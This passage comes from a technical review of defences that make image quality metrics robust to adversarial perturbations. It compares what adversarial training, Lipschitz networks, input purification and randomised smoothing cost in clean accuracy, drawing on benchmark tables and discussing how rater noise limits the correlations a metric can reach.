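| | Anchored | 0.941 | 0.832 | 0.597 | 0.813 | 259 |

Anchoring loses the least clean accuracy and gives the best protection on all three metrics. Its clean accuracy is higher than that of adjusted labels by 0.034 for BiRQA and 0.019 for TOPIQ, but by only 0.008 for LPIPS. Anchoring still recovers less than half of the accuracy lost to AutoAttack. For BiRQA, the attack lowers SROCC by 0.604, and anchoring recovers 0.247 of that.

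The plain versions lose a lot of clean accuracy and gain almost no robustness. BiRQA's SROCC under FGSM, for example, rises only from 0.568 to 0.571. This is odd, because a network trained against ten-step PGD would normally resist a one-step attack of the same size. A fixed AlexNet could explain the poor result for LPIPS, but TOPIQ and BiRQA behave the same way. The plain baseline was probably weak, so the comparison with adjusted labels is a more useful test of anchoring.

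BiRQA's clean loss of 0.013 is also uncertain, because a comparison of design variants in the same paper gives the undefended metric an SROCC of 0.942 on KADID-10k instead of 0.954, which would make the loss 0.001. The table contradicts the paper's statement that the anchored version has the highest SROCC even on unattacked images, so that statement can't count as evidence that the metric can gain robustness without losing clean accuracy on this dataset.

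BiRQA's texture map records whether each pixel is brighter or darker than its neighbours, and a yes-or-no comparison has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. If the implementation uses hard comparisons, gradient attacks get no useful gradient from that map, so tests that use them may underestimate what an attacker could do. However, black-box attacks, which don't need gradients, did less damage than AutoAttack in the BAPPS tests below. We would expect them to do more damage if the robustness came mainly from hidden gradients.

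### Other datasets

The loss in clean accuracy is slightly smaller when the test and training images come from different datasets. The table gives BiRQA's clean SROCC on three older full-reference datasets, before and after anchoring.

| Test set | Trained on KADID-10k | Trained on PIPAL |
|---|---|---|
| LIVE | 0.977 → 0.968 | 0.933 → 0.921 |
| CSIQ | 0.967 → 0.959 | 0.912 → 0.909 |
| TID2013 | 0.921 → 0.916 | 0.824 → 0.817 |

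SROCC falls in all six cases, by 0.007 on average. Each fall is small, but their consistency suggests that the loss is real. In tests within a single dataset, the loss ranges from 0.005 on CSIQ to 0.014 on PieAPP, another set of human choices. The loss on PIPAL is 0.013 in these tests but 0.007 in the paper's bootstrap test.

The choice of metric affects clean accuracy more than the defence does. Anchored BiRQA performs about as well across datasets as undefended TOPIQ, and on KADID-10k its clean SROCC is 0.048 higher than that of undefended LPIPS. Replacing LPIPS with anchored BiRQA therefore improves both accuracy and robustness, though undefended BiRQA would be more accurate still.

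On BAPPS, Gushchin and colleagues again used a budget of 8/255. Square Attack is a black-box attack that changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help the attack.

| Metric | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.742 → 0.736 | 0.135 → 0.459 | 0.511 → 0.643 |
| TOPIQ | 0.784 → 0.775 | 0.341 → 0.552 | 0.542 → 0.658 |
| BiRQA | 0.794 → 0.782 | 0.376 → 0.580 | 0.571 → 0.690 |

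Random guessing would give about 0.5. Under AutoAttack, anchored LPIPS is still worse than guessing, and anchored BiRQA is only moderately better. The clean losses of 0.006 to 0.012 are more significant than they look because the whole useful range, from guessing to undefended BiRQA, is only about 0.29.

### LipSim limits sensitivity by construction

Adversarial training comes with no guarantee against new attacks. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) instead built a network in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. The whole network f then satisfies

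‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖,

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. Mathematicians call such a function 1-Lipschitz.

LipSim shortens each output vector to a length of 1 and defines the distance between two images as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A perturbation of length ‖δ‖ therefore cannot change the distance by more than ‖δ‖. For a choice between two images x₀ and x₁, there is a sharper result. The choice stays the same for every perturbation of the original shorter than

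r = |d(x, x₀) − d(x, x₁)| / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖.

If the two distances are 0.30 and 0.20 and the vectors for x₀ and x₁ are 0.5 apart, r is 0.10/0.5 = 0.2. For the same separation between the vectors, a larger gap between the distances means LipSim can withstand a larger perturbation. Computing r takes only one pass of each image through the network, whereas certified smoothing needs many noisy copies.

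Ghazanfari and colleagues first trained the network to reproduce the outputs of DreamSim, which combines three large vision networks, on photographs from ImageNet. They then fine-tuned it on NIGHTS, a set of generated images for which people chose which of two variants was more similar to a reference. The variants differ in things like pose, perspective and the number of objects, so NIGHTS is more about content than image quality.

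The table shows accuracy on NIGHTS in percent. The training margin is the target gap between the two distances during fine-tuning. A choice counts as certified at a given length if it is correct and no perturbation up to that length can change it.

| Metric | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | – | – | – |
| LipSim, margin 0.2 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 35.4 | 11.2 |
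| LipSim, margin 0.5 | 82.9 | 66.4 | 44.9 | 23.5 |

The guarantee lowers clean accuracy by 11 to 13 points, and a larger margin trades more accuracy for robustness. The certified lengths are very short. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so changing each by 8 grey levels (8/255) gives a perturbation with a length of 12.2. The longest certified length in the table is 108/255, or 0.42, which spread evenly would change each value by only 0.28 grey levels.

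LipSim resists longer perturbations in practice, but without a guarantee. At a length of 3, an attack left it with 61.8% accuracy and DreamSim with 0.9%. Croce and colleagues later measured 46.6% and 53.1% for two LipSim versions at the same length. Here too, accuracy depends heavily on the attack. When each pixel value could change by at most 0.03, ordinary PGD left LipSim with 75.3% accuracy, but APGD, which adapts its step size, left it with 15.2%.

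Some of the lost accuracy has causes other than the limit on sensitivity. LipSim is a convolutional network that learned from ImageNet alone, while DreamSim's three networks had much more pretraining. It isn't clear that LipSim loses any accuracy on BAPPS. Ghazanfari and colleagues report 78.5% for DreamSim and 73.5% to 74.3% for LipSim, but Croce and colleagues report 73.1% for DreamSim and 73.1% to 74.2% for LipSim. The two sets of figures may differ because Croce and colleagues give the six types of distortion equal weight.

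### When adversarial training improves agreement

CLIP can serve as a similarity metric without any training on human judgements. It turns each image into a vector, and images with similar vectors count as similar. Croce and colleagues adversarially trained several CLIP networks on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, using two existing methods. FARE needs no labels. It minimises

max_δ ‖f_orig(x) − f(x + δ)‖²,

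so the new network f should give a perturbed image the same vector that the original network gave the clean one. TeCoA uses the ImageNet categories and trains the network to match perturbed images with the right category name. Croce and colleagues also applied FARE to DINO, a network that learned from images without captions or labels.

The table gives accuracy in percent, with attacks at 4/255. ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16 are two network designs, one convolutional and one a transformer.

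| Network | Training | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, attacked | ImageNet categories, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ConvNeXt-B | Original | 87.2 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 | 71.8 |
| | FARE | 90.6 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 19.0 | 62.6 |
| | TeCoA | 92.3 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 26.8 | 67.1 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | Original | 85.1 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 0.1 | 70.1 |
| | FARE | 90.6 | 71.5 | 74.1 | 19.3 | 61.2 |
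| | TeCoA | 91.9 | 79.4 | 74.0 | 27.8 | 64.0 |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | Original | 90.2 | 1.1 | 71.5 | 0.1 | – |
| | FARE | 90.9 | 72.2 | 74.4 | 23.7 | – |

Adversarial training improves agreement with human judgements on clean images in every case, by about 6 points on BAPPS for the CLIP networks. It also lowers the same networks' accuracy at recognising ImageNet categories by 5 to 9 points. Whether robustness reduces accuracy therefore depends on the task, even for a single network.

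The robustness on NIGHTS seems genuine. For the ConvNeXt-B network trained with FARE, increasing the attack from 50 to 1,000 steps left accuracy at 74.3%, and a black-box attack with 5,000 queries found no further failures. On BAPPS, however, all the robust networks do much worse than guessing under attack. The two images in a BAPPS pair are distorted copies of the same patch and often differ only subtly, so a small change to the original can easily reverse the metric's choice between them. Quality assessment usually involves similarly subtle differences.

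Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that have no meaning for people and strengthens those tied to shape and content. Some earlier work fits this idea. Tsipras and colleagues (2018) found that the gradients of robust classifiers follow edges and other visible features much more closely than the gradients of ordinary classifiers do. In *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, Harrington and Deza (2022) asked people to tell apart images synthesised to match a network's features, and concluded that robust features capture peripheral vision better than ordinary ones.

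But robust networks are not closer to biological vision in every respect. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from two visual areas of the macaque brain and found that adversarial training did not make the networks more similar to the brain. The robust networks resembled each other but not the brain. Better agreement on BAPPS is therefore no reason to expect better agreement with MOS.

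### Why do the results disagree?

Most of the difference probably comes from what each model had learned before it was defended. LPIPS, TOPIQ and BiRQA had already learned from human judgements, so their features, including any fragile ones, were useful for predicting those judgements. CLIP had not, and many of the features it uses to match images with captions may only add noise to a similarity score, in which case removing them would help.

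Croce and colleagues' results support this. Before fine-tuning on NIGHTS, the robust versions of ConvNeXt-B were 3 to 5 points ahead of the original network. After fine-tuning, the original reached 95.4% on that dataset and the robust versions reached 95.3% and 95.0%. The advantage shrinks a great deal but doesn't always disappear, as the ViT-B/16 network trained with FARE kept a lead of 1.2 points.

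The gain on BAPPS also looks like catching up. Among all the networks that Croce and colleagues tested without fine-tuning, the originals score between 65.6% and 71.5%, and the robust versions score between 73.2% and 74.4%. Gushchin and colleagues report the same R-LPIPS score on clean BAPPS pairs as Croce and colleagues, 72.8%, which suggests that the two papers' scores are roughly comparable. If so, anchored BiRQA, at 78.2%, scores well above every robust CLIP network.

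The type of distortion matters as well. The table shows clean BAPPS accuracy for the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, before and after FARE.

| Type of distortion | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on NIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 77.9 → 78.3 | 81.0 → 79.7 |
| From neural networks | 81.9 → 87.3 | 85.5 → 86.6 |
| Super-resolution | 68.9 → 75.9 | 72.8 → 76.9 |
| Deblurring | 55.5 → 64.9 | 57.4 → 65.4 |
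| Colourisation | 60.3 → 70.1 | 66.9 → 72.1 |
| Frame interpolation | 65.2 → 68.2 | 64.0 → 66.4 |

Accuracy on traditional distortions barely improves without fine-tuning and falls by 1.3 points with it. R-LPIPS also lost most of its accuracy on this group. Robust DINO is an exception, gaining 1.8 points on traditional distortions, but the pattern appears in metrics with very different networks and training. It fits the fragile-cue explanation better than the idea that developers lack data, because a lack of data would not obviously affect noise and blur more than other distortions. KADID-10k consists entirely of artificial distortions, many of them traditional, so we would expect a loss of clean accuracy there.

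Differences in pretraining seem less important. CLIP learned from about two billion captioned images, but DINO, which learned without captions, also gains. DINO's gains are smaller, perhaps because the original DINO was already better than CLIP at these tasks.

The amount of data used for the adversarial training itself is harder to rule out. ImageNet has over a million photographs, while KADID-10k has 81 originals. FARE also resembles the robust self-training of Raghunathan and colleagues, because the original network supplies the targets and the training needs no labels. If more data were enough to remove the trade-off, FARE should have preserved CLIP's accuracy on other tasks. Instead, average accuracy on 13 other classification datasets fell from 71.6% to 60.2% for the ConvNeXt-B network, and the score for finding photographs of the same Paris landmark fell from 74.6 to 64.1 out of 100.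 However, the training went through ImageNet only twice, and a longer run might have lost less.

Croce and colleagues leave image quality assessment to future work. A direct test would be to fit the original and robust versions of one CLIP network to the same MOS data, then compare their clean SROCC for each type of distortion. If the robust version still scored higher after fitting, developers could get robustness and better clean accuracy from the same pretrained network. If it scored lower, mainly on faint noise and blur, they would have to decide how much those distortions matter for their application.

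## What do input cleaning and certified smoothing cost?

Purification and certified smoothing mostly change the images a metric scores rather than its weights, so a developer can add them to a finished metric. In the defence benchmark by Gushchin and colleagues, the effect of purification on clean SROCC ranged from a gain of 0.02 to a loss of 0.18. Mirroring the image had the best clean result but gave no protection against an attacker who knew about it. Smoothing's guarantee covers only very small perturbations. In its plain form, smoothing has lowered clean SROCC by 0.13 to 0.43, and it can make scoring hundreds of times slower.

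### Cleaning an image changes its quality

A classifier can still recognise a cat after JPEG compression or slight blurring. A quality metric should lower its score for both, so purification can add defects that the metric is meant to detect. It can also remove them. Suppose a metric correctly scores two unattacked photographs, giving a grainy one 55 and a slightly soft one 65. If a denoiser removes the grain and the first photograph then scores 70, the metric ranks the two in the wrong order.

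Blurring degrades sharp images most. It might lower a sharp photograph's score from 80 to 60 but an already blurred one's only from 45 to 43. The sharp photograph still ranks higher, but the gap has shrunk from 35 points to 17, so the metric's ordinary errors are more likely to reverse the order.

Purification can also look more effective than it is if a developer tests it only on attacked images. In *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics*, Gushchin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2024) tested 16 purification methods on LinearityIQA. Gaussian blur changed the scores of unattacked images by 24% on average, but blurred images that had been attacked with FGSM-type methods scored only 11% away from the original scores. The attack raises the score and blurring lowers it, so the two errors partly cancel.

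DiffPure shows the same pattern, with a change of 15% on unattacked images and 8% after FGSM-type attacks. It adds noise to the image to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The output tends to be slightly blurred. Gushchin and colleagues sharpened it afterwards, which improved the results a little.

Viewers who compared the purified images preferred the output of DiffPure-based methods and of two restoration networks, Real-ESRGAN and MPRNet. An attractive output is not necessarily an advantage here, because the metric should score the image it received, not a repaired version.

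### How the defence benchmark works

The 2025 version of the benchmark covers 30 defences, 14 attacks and nine no-reference metrics. It uses four image sets: KonIQ-10k, KADID-10k, the unrated photographs of NIPS-2017, and the AI-generated pictures of AGIQA-3K. The figures below come from the 2024 version, which tested 25 defences and seven metrics on KonIQ-10k alone.

For that version, Gushchin and colleagues sorted the photographs into ten groups by detail, colourfulness and MOS, and drew 100 from each group. Nine of the attacks are white-box and five are black-box, each with weak, medium and strong settings. Because the black-box attacks are slow, the researchers ran them on only 50 images.

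In the adaptive tests, the attacker treats the defence as part of the metric and can follow gradients through both. This requires usable gradients, which ordinary JPEG lacks because it rounds numbers, and a small change in the input usually leaves the rounded values unchanged. The benchmark therefore includes DiffJPEG, which replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation.

### A defence can look free until the attacker knows of it

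The table gives average SROCC with MOS for ten of the 17 purification methods. DISCO is a network that rebuilds the image from local patterns.

| Defence | Clean | Non-adaptive attack | Adaptive attack | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.748 | 0.453 | – | 0 |
| Mirroring | 0.768 | 0.710 | 0.356 | 0.01 |
| JPEG | 0.735 | 0.718 | – | 328 |
| DiffJPEG | 0.729 | 0.703 | 0.651 | 27 |
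| Random noise | 0.707 | 0.693 | 0.567 | 32 |
| Real-ESRGAN | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.552 | 6 |
| DISCO | 0.688 | 0.677 | 0.505 | 72 |
| Resizing | 0.688 | 0.598 | 0.241 | 0.4 |
| MPRNet | 0.646 | 0.562 | 0.517 | 89 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.569 | 0.347 | 0.278 | 2 |
| DiffPure | 0.566 | 0.549 | 0.466 | 2,627 |

Mirroring takes almost no time and recovers most of the SROCC lost to the attack, but SROCC falls to 0.356 once the attacker knows about the defence. Mirroring also seems to improve clean accuracy by 0.02. This gain is probably an accident of the test, since there is no obvious reason why mirroring should make a metric more accurate. If so, the clean losses of similar size for JPEG and DiffJPEG may not mean much either.

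All 15 purification methods that Gushchin and colleagues tested against both non-adaptive and adaptive attacks did worse against the adaptive ones, and eight of them did worse than the undefended metrics. The size of the drop is hard to predict from the non-adaptive result. For example, resizing slightly beats Real-ESRGAN in the non-adaptive tests but falls to less than half its SROCC in the adaptive ones.

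The adaptive figures are probably not strictly comparable with the undefended 0.453. Mirroring doesn't make a metric less sensitive, because an attacker can mirror any perturbation that works on the mirrored image. An adaptive attack should therefore bring SROCC back to roughly 0.453, not to 0.356. The adaptive attacks may have been stronger on average, or a different mix of attacks. DiffPure's adaptive SROCC is only 0.013 above the undefended figure but 0.110 above the figure for mirroring, which may be the fairer baseline. Results also vary widely between metrics and attacks, with a spread of 0.19 around the adaptive average for mirroring.

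Blurring was a poor defence even in the non-adaptive tests, where attackers didn't know about it. Gaussian blur, median blur, unsharp masking and a method that shrinks and re-enlarges the image all left SROCC below 0.453. Gaussian blur reduced the average score error after an attack from 60% of the metric's range to 18%, but it also lost differences between images, so their ranking got worse.

DiffJPEG has the best adaptive result by a clear margin, and its clean loss is only 0.019. I don't expect it to hold up this well against every attacker, given JPEG's record as a defence for classifiers. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* recounts that early work found JPEG weakened attacks even at a fairly high quality setting, but Shin and Song then greatly reduced this protection by computing perturbations through a differentiable approximation of JPEG.

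*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) reports that the resulting perturbations survived both compression and decompression. The lack of a figure for adaptive attacks on ordinary JPEG therefore doesn't show that JPEG is safe, since an attacker could compute the perturbation through DiffJPEG.

Random noise, random cropping and random rotation are harder to adapt to, because the attacker doesn't know which version of the image the metric will receive. The attacker usually responds by averaging the gradient over many random draws, so how well these defences score depends on how many draws the attacker has the compute to average.

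### The settings were chosen for robustness

Many purification methods have an adjustable strength, such as the JPEG quality level or the width of the blur. Gushchin and colleagues tried five settings for each of these methods and reported the one with the highest SROCC under non-adaptive attack. The benchmark's online leaderboard (MSU, 2024) selects settings the same way and shows only non-adaptive results for purification.

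The clean figures therefore don't show the smallest clean loss possible with each method. For example, strong compression might give a clean SROCC of 0.70 and an attacked SROCC of 0.68, while mild compression might give 0.74 and 0.65. The table would list only the strong setting, with a clean loss of about 0.05. A developer who expected few attacks might prefer the mild setting, which would lose less than 0.01.

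The attacked figures have the opposite bias. Picking the best of five results on the same images used for the final figure makes that figure slightly too high. Mirroring, DISCO and the restoration networks had no setting to adjust, so they didn't get this advantage. The setting that works best against an attacker who ignores the defence may also not be the best against an adaptive attacker.

Purification also affects every image, attacked or not, unless the developer can detect attacks. With a reliable detector, the metric could score ordinary images without purifying them, and clean accuracy would suffer only from false alarms.

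### Random transformations work better with an original

Full-reference metrics can avoid part of the problem by changing both images in the same way. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, applied this idea to the version of LPIPS that uses VGG, another object-recognition network. To compute one distance, E-LPIPS:

1. shifts both images by the same random amount, up to seven pixels;
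2. mirrors them at random and may swap their horizontal and vertical axes;
3. shuffles the colour channels and darkens each by a random factor;
4. sometimes shrinks both images, by a factor of up to eight;
5. compares them with a network that randomly switches off 1% of its units.

The final distance is the average over many such draws. If one image is blurrier than the other, it usually stays blurrier after both are shifted and darkened, so the comparison still makes sense.

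Clean accuracy hardly changed. On BAPPS, E-LPIPS had a two-alternative accuracy of 69.16%, compared with 68.65% for ordinary LPIPS with VGG and 70.07% for a version with a smaller network. Kettunen and colleagues conclude that E-LPIPS gains robustness without losing accuracy. That seems fair for the method as a whole, but E-LPIPS also compares more of the network's layers and pools its responses differently, which could have hidden a small loss of accuracy from the random transformations.

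The attacks on E-LPIPS were adaptive and averaged over its random transformations. One attack pulled an image towards a different picture while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original as small as that of a slightly noisy copy. Its pixel distance from the original could reach 16 times that of the noisy copy with ordinary LPIPS, but only three times with E-LPIPS. Each group of transformations lowered this figure, with colour changes taking it from 10.8 to 6.3 and random shrinking taking it to 4.6.

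The other attack made a small change to an image that increased its measured distance from the original as much as possible. Ordinary LPIPS rated the altered copy 3.1 times as far from the original as an average unrelated photograph. E-LPIPS reduced this ratio to 0.63, a big improvement but still a serious error for such a small change.

Similar random transformations had already failed to protect classifiers. Kettunen and colleagues suggest that classifiers are easier to fool because an attacker only has to change the final output, whereas LPIPS compares responses throughout the network. A no-reference metric also has a single output, so by this reasoning random transformations should protect it less than they protect LPIPS. The adaptive results for random cropping (0.441) and rotation (0.502) are consistent with this. However, the E-LPIPS tests used only 30 images and didn't measure two-alternative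 accuracy under attack. R-LPIPS also looked fairly robust until Croce and colleagues attacked it with 100 steps in 2025.

A single E-LPIPS draw takes about 10% longer than LPIPS. Kettunen and colleagues recommend at least 300 draws for a precise distance, which takes about 330 times as long as LPIPS, but one draw per step is generally enough when training another network with the metric.

### Certifying a class

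None of these methods can rule out a better attack. Randomised smoothing can, within a limited distance. It was designed for classifiers, so Gushchin and colleagues first divided each metric's score range into ten classes, with two more for scores outside the range. The method then works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Score every copy and note its class.
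3. Report the class with the most votes, or abstain if the vote is too close.
4. Compute a radius R within which no perturbation can change the winning class.

The radius is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A is a cautious low estimate of the winner's share of the votes and p_B a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. If the winner has 84% of the votes and the runner-up 16%, R equals σ.

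The certificate covers every attack within the radius, including adaptive ones, but it guarantees only that the class will stay the same, not that it is correct. Images in the same class also can't be ranked against each other. This would barely matter with ten equally full classes, since a perfect metric would still have an SROCC of 0.995. If nearly all the images were split equally among three classes, the limit would be 0.943.

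### Certifying a score

Median smoothing keeps the continuous score. The metric again scores many noisy copies, but it reports the median. For any perturbation of Euclidean length up to ε, the median for the attacked image must lie between two percentiles of the scores for the clean image's noisy copies:

lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ).

If ε is twice σ, the bounds are the 2.3rd and 97.7th percentiles. Among 2,000 copies sorted by score, these are about the 46th and the 1,955th. If those two copies score 57 and 63, no perturbation of length ε can move the reported score outside that range.

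The proof depends on how much the noisy copies of the original image overlap with those of the attacked image. An attack shifts the centre of the noise by at most ε, which here is two standard deviations. If 97.7% of the original's noisy copies score below some value, then at least half of the attacked image's copies must also score below it, so the attacked median can't exceed that value. The percentiles are only estimated from 2,000 copies, so the bounds have to be slightly wider, and they hold with high confidence rather than certainty.

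Plain smoothing lowers clean accuracy so much because it adds noise, which is itself a defect. *Stochastic BIQA* (Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) used noise with a standard deviation of 0.12 or 0.18, which is 31 or 46 grey levels. At that strength, even the best photograph looks bad, so the scores bunch together and their correlation with MOS falls.

Placing a denoiser between the noise and the metric recovers much of the loss. The guarantee still holds because the noise is still added first, and everything after it counts as part of the metric in the proof. The earlier version of this method trains the denoiser only to restore pixels. Shumitskaya and colleagues propose DMS-IQA, which also trains the denoiser so that the metric keeps its original scores and ranks images in the order of their MOS.

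The table shows how much clean SROCC each version loses, averaged over five no-reference metrics. SPAQ is a set of 11,125 rated smartphone photographs. The last column gives the average width of the certified range for DMS-IQA, as a share of the metric's full range.

| Dataset | Certified length | Plain smoothing | With denoiser | DMS-IQA | Certified width, DMS-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KonIQ-10k | 0.06 | 0.254 | 0.102 | 0.061 | 1.0% |
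| | 0.36 | 0.384 | 0.143 | 0.085 | 4.3% |
| LIVE Challenge | 0.06 | 0.291 | 0.051 | 0.022 | 1.6% |
| | 0.36 | 0.434 | 0.064 | 0.037 | 7.1% |
| SPAQ | 0.06 | 0.128 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.5% |
| | 0.36 | 0.254 | 0.036 | 0.023 | 6.3% |

DMS-IQA loses the least SROCC in every row, but its losses on KonIQ-10k are still larger than with well-tuned adversarial training. Shumitskaya and colleagues chose the noise levels partly to keep SROCC high, and report that correlations become poor at noise levels above 0.18, even with a denoiser. The denoiser also needs suitable training images. When they trained it on a single dataset and tested it on KADID-10k, SROCC fell by 0.07 to 0.13, compared with 0.04 after training on all three datasets.

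### How much protection does the certificate give?

The certified lengths are much shorter than those of ordinary attacks. Spread evenly over a 512 × 384 colour image, a length of 0.36 changes each value by 0.12 grey levels. An attack that changes every value by the full 8/255 has a length of 24, 67 times as long. Adding more noise would extend the certificate but lower clean accuracy further. With 2,000 copies, ε can be at most about 3.3 times σ, so even the stronger setting could certify a length of at most about 0.59. The certificate is more useful against attacks that change very few pixels, since a length of 0.36 allows a single colour value to change by 92 grey levels.

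The guarantee is useful for the attacks it covers. On 100 KonIQ-10k images, attacks of length 0.36 raised the scores of undefended metrics by an average of 5.0% of their range. For DMS-IQA, the certificate limits the average rise to 2.1% for any attack of that length. The measured rise was only 0.14%, but Shumitskaya and colleagues appear to have computed the perturbations against the undefended metrics, so an attacker who targeted DMS-IQA itself could probably get closer to the limit.

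Gushchin and colleagues measured smoothing against the much larger perturbations in their benchmark, where the certificate no longer applies.

| Method | What it certifies | Clean SROCC | SROCC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | Class | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| With a denoiser | Class | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| With one-step diffusion | Class | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| With multi-step diffusion | Class | 0.78 | 0.76 |
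| Median smoothing | Score | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| With a denoiser | Score | 0.79 | 0.75 |

These results come from only ten images per attack because smoothing is so slow, although they look like the best in the benchmark, with hardly any loss under attack for the diffusion versions. With ten images, swapping two that are three ranks apart changes SROCC by 0.11. The clean figures of 0.78 and 0.79 also can't be compared with the undefended 0.748, which comes from 1,000 images, so they don't show that smoothing improves clean accuracy. The class-based methods also abstained on 5% to 10% of images, giving no score for them.

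A larger test from August 2025 gave less favourable results. *FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) compared smoothing methods on about 2,000 images, a fifth of KonIQ-10k. The figures are clean SROCC, averaged over DBCNN, HyperIQA and KonCept512.

| Method | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | 0.66 | 0.38 | −0.04 | 4.2 |
| With a denoiser | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 7.9 |
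| DMS-IQA | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.9 |
| FS-IQA | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 6.9 |

Replacing the median with a mean, or with a mean that leaves out the extremes, made no difference to SROCC, so the loss comes from the noise, not from how the method combines scores. Full-reference metrics did no better. On KADID-10k, the average SROCC for LPIPS, DISTS and DreamSim with DMS-IQA fell from 0.78 at the lowest noise level to 0.49 at the highest.

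Smoothing may be too slow to use even if its accuracy is acceptable. At 7.9 seconds per image, scoring KonIQ-10k once would take 22 hours on the hardware in this test. In *Stochastic BIQA*, Shumitskaya and colleagues report that DMS-IQA slows scoring by a factor of about 300.

### Adding the noise later

FS-IQA, the last method in the table, seems to avoid the loss of accuracy. It runs the image through most of the network once, reduces the result to 512 features, and adds the noise to those. A small final network then scores 2,000 noisy sets of features, and FS-IQA reports the median. Because the image itself has no added noise, the metric can still detect faint grain and blur. Without the certificate, scoring takes 33 milliseconds.

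The noise levels in the table are not equivalent, however. For FS-IQA, σ describes noise in the features, and the protection this gives against changes to pixels depends on the network. Shumitskaya and colleagues estimate the protected length as

ε = σ / ‖J‖,

where ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which the network stretches a very small change to the image. If σ is 0.1 and the factor is 0.5, the protected length is 0.2. A fair comparison would fix the protected length and the width of the certified range, and then compare SROCC.

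The formula also relies on a linear approximation of the network around the image. If the network becomes steeper a short distance away, a perturbation shorter than ε could move the features further than the calculated limit. FS-IQA's guarantee is therefore sound for the noisy features but only an estimate for pixels, whereas the limits in DMS-IQA and LipSim hold for every perturbation up to the stated length.

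Part of FS-IQA's high SROCC may come from extra training, because it fits its final layers to the MOS of the training images, while plain median smoothing uses the metric unchanged. This difference matters most for the full-reference metrics, because fitting LPIPS or DreamSim to KADID-10k could raise their SROCC on that dataset even without a defence. FS-IQA scores about 0.89 there.

Shumitskaya and colleagues also attacked KonCept512 with ten steps of I-FGSM, using perturbations far larger than the protected length. The undefended metric's scores rose by up to 60%, while FS-IQA's fell. They interpret the fall as matching human perception, since the attacked images look worse. But the attack was meant to raise scores, so an effective adaptive attack would not have lowered them. The perturbations may have been computed for the undefended metric, or the attack may have failed to find a useful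 gradient. Either way, a stronger attack on FS-IQA itself could do more damage.

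## How large must a difference in correlation be to count?

Many defences lower clean SROCC by only 0.005 to 0.02, which is small enough to arise by chance. Measured SROCC varies because each MOS comes from a limited number of raters, each test set contains a limited number of images, and training the same metric twice gives slightly different results. With about 2,000 unrelated test images, a paired test can detect differences of 0.003 to 0.009, but retraining alone can shift SROCC by 0.005. A gap of less than 0.01 between two single training runs is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

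### Rater noise limits the correlation

A MOS estimates the average that an unlimited number of raters would give. If individual ratings of an image have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 30 ratings has a standard error of 20/√30 = 3.65 points, or a variance of 13.3. Suppose that the true averages have a standard deviation of 15 points across images, or a variance of 225. The reliability of the MOS, which is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between images, is then

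225 / (225 + 13.3) ≈ 0.94.

Even a metric that predicted every true average exactly would have a PLCC with the MOS of only √0.94 ≈ 0.97. With five raters, this ceiling would be 0.86.

Rater noise lowers every metric's PLCC by the same factor. In the example with 30 raters, true correlations of 0.95 and 0.94 would appear as 0.923 and 0.913, so the gap hardly changes. The ceiling therefore matters more for interpreting a high score than for comparing two metrics.

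Dataset builders publish rater agreement in two forms. One is the correlation between the MOS from two random halves of the raters. The other is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in single ratings that comes from differences between images. The Spearman–Brown formula converts either into the reliability of the full MOS:

reliability = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

When R is the correlation between split halves, k is 2. When R is the ICC, k is the number of ratings per image. The KonIQ-10k figures come from Hosu and colleagues, the KADID-10k figures from *DeepFL-IQA* (Lin, Hosu and Saupe, 2020), and the LIVE Challenge figures from *Massive Online Crowdsourced Study of Subjective and Objective Picture Quality* (2015). The last two columns are estimates from the formula, which is only approximate for SROCC.

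| Dataset | Ratings per image | Published agreement | Reliability | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KonIQ-10k | 120 | Split-half SROCC 0.973 | 0.986 | 0.993 |
| KADID-10k | 30 | ICC 0.66 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| LIVE Challenge | 175 | Split-half SROCC 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

Good metrics are still well below these ceilings. KonCept512 has an SROCC of 0.921 on KonIQ-10k, which Hosu and colleagues found to be about as good as the average of nine raters.

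The ceilings apply only if new raters come from the same population and follow the same instructions. Hosu and colleagues also compared their crowd workers with 11 freelance photographers on 187 images. As they added crowd ratings, the typical gap between the two groups levelled off at 11 points out of 100. The groups disagreed partly about blurred backgrounds, which the crowd marked down and the photographers considered artistic.

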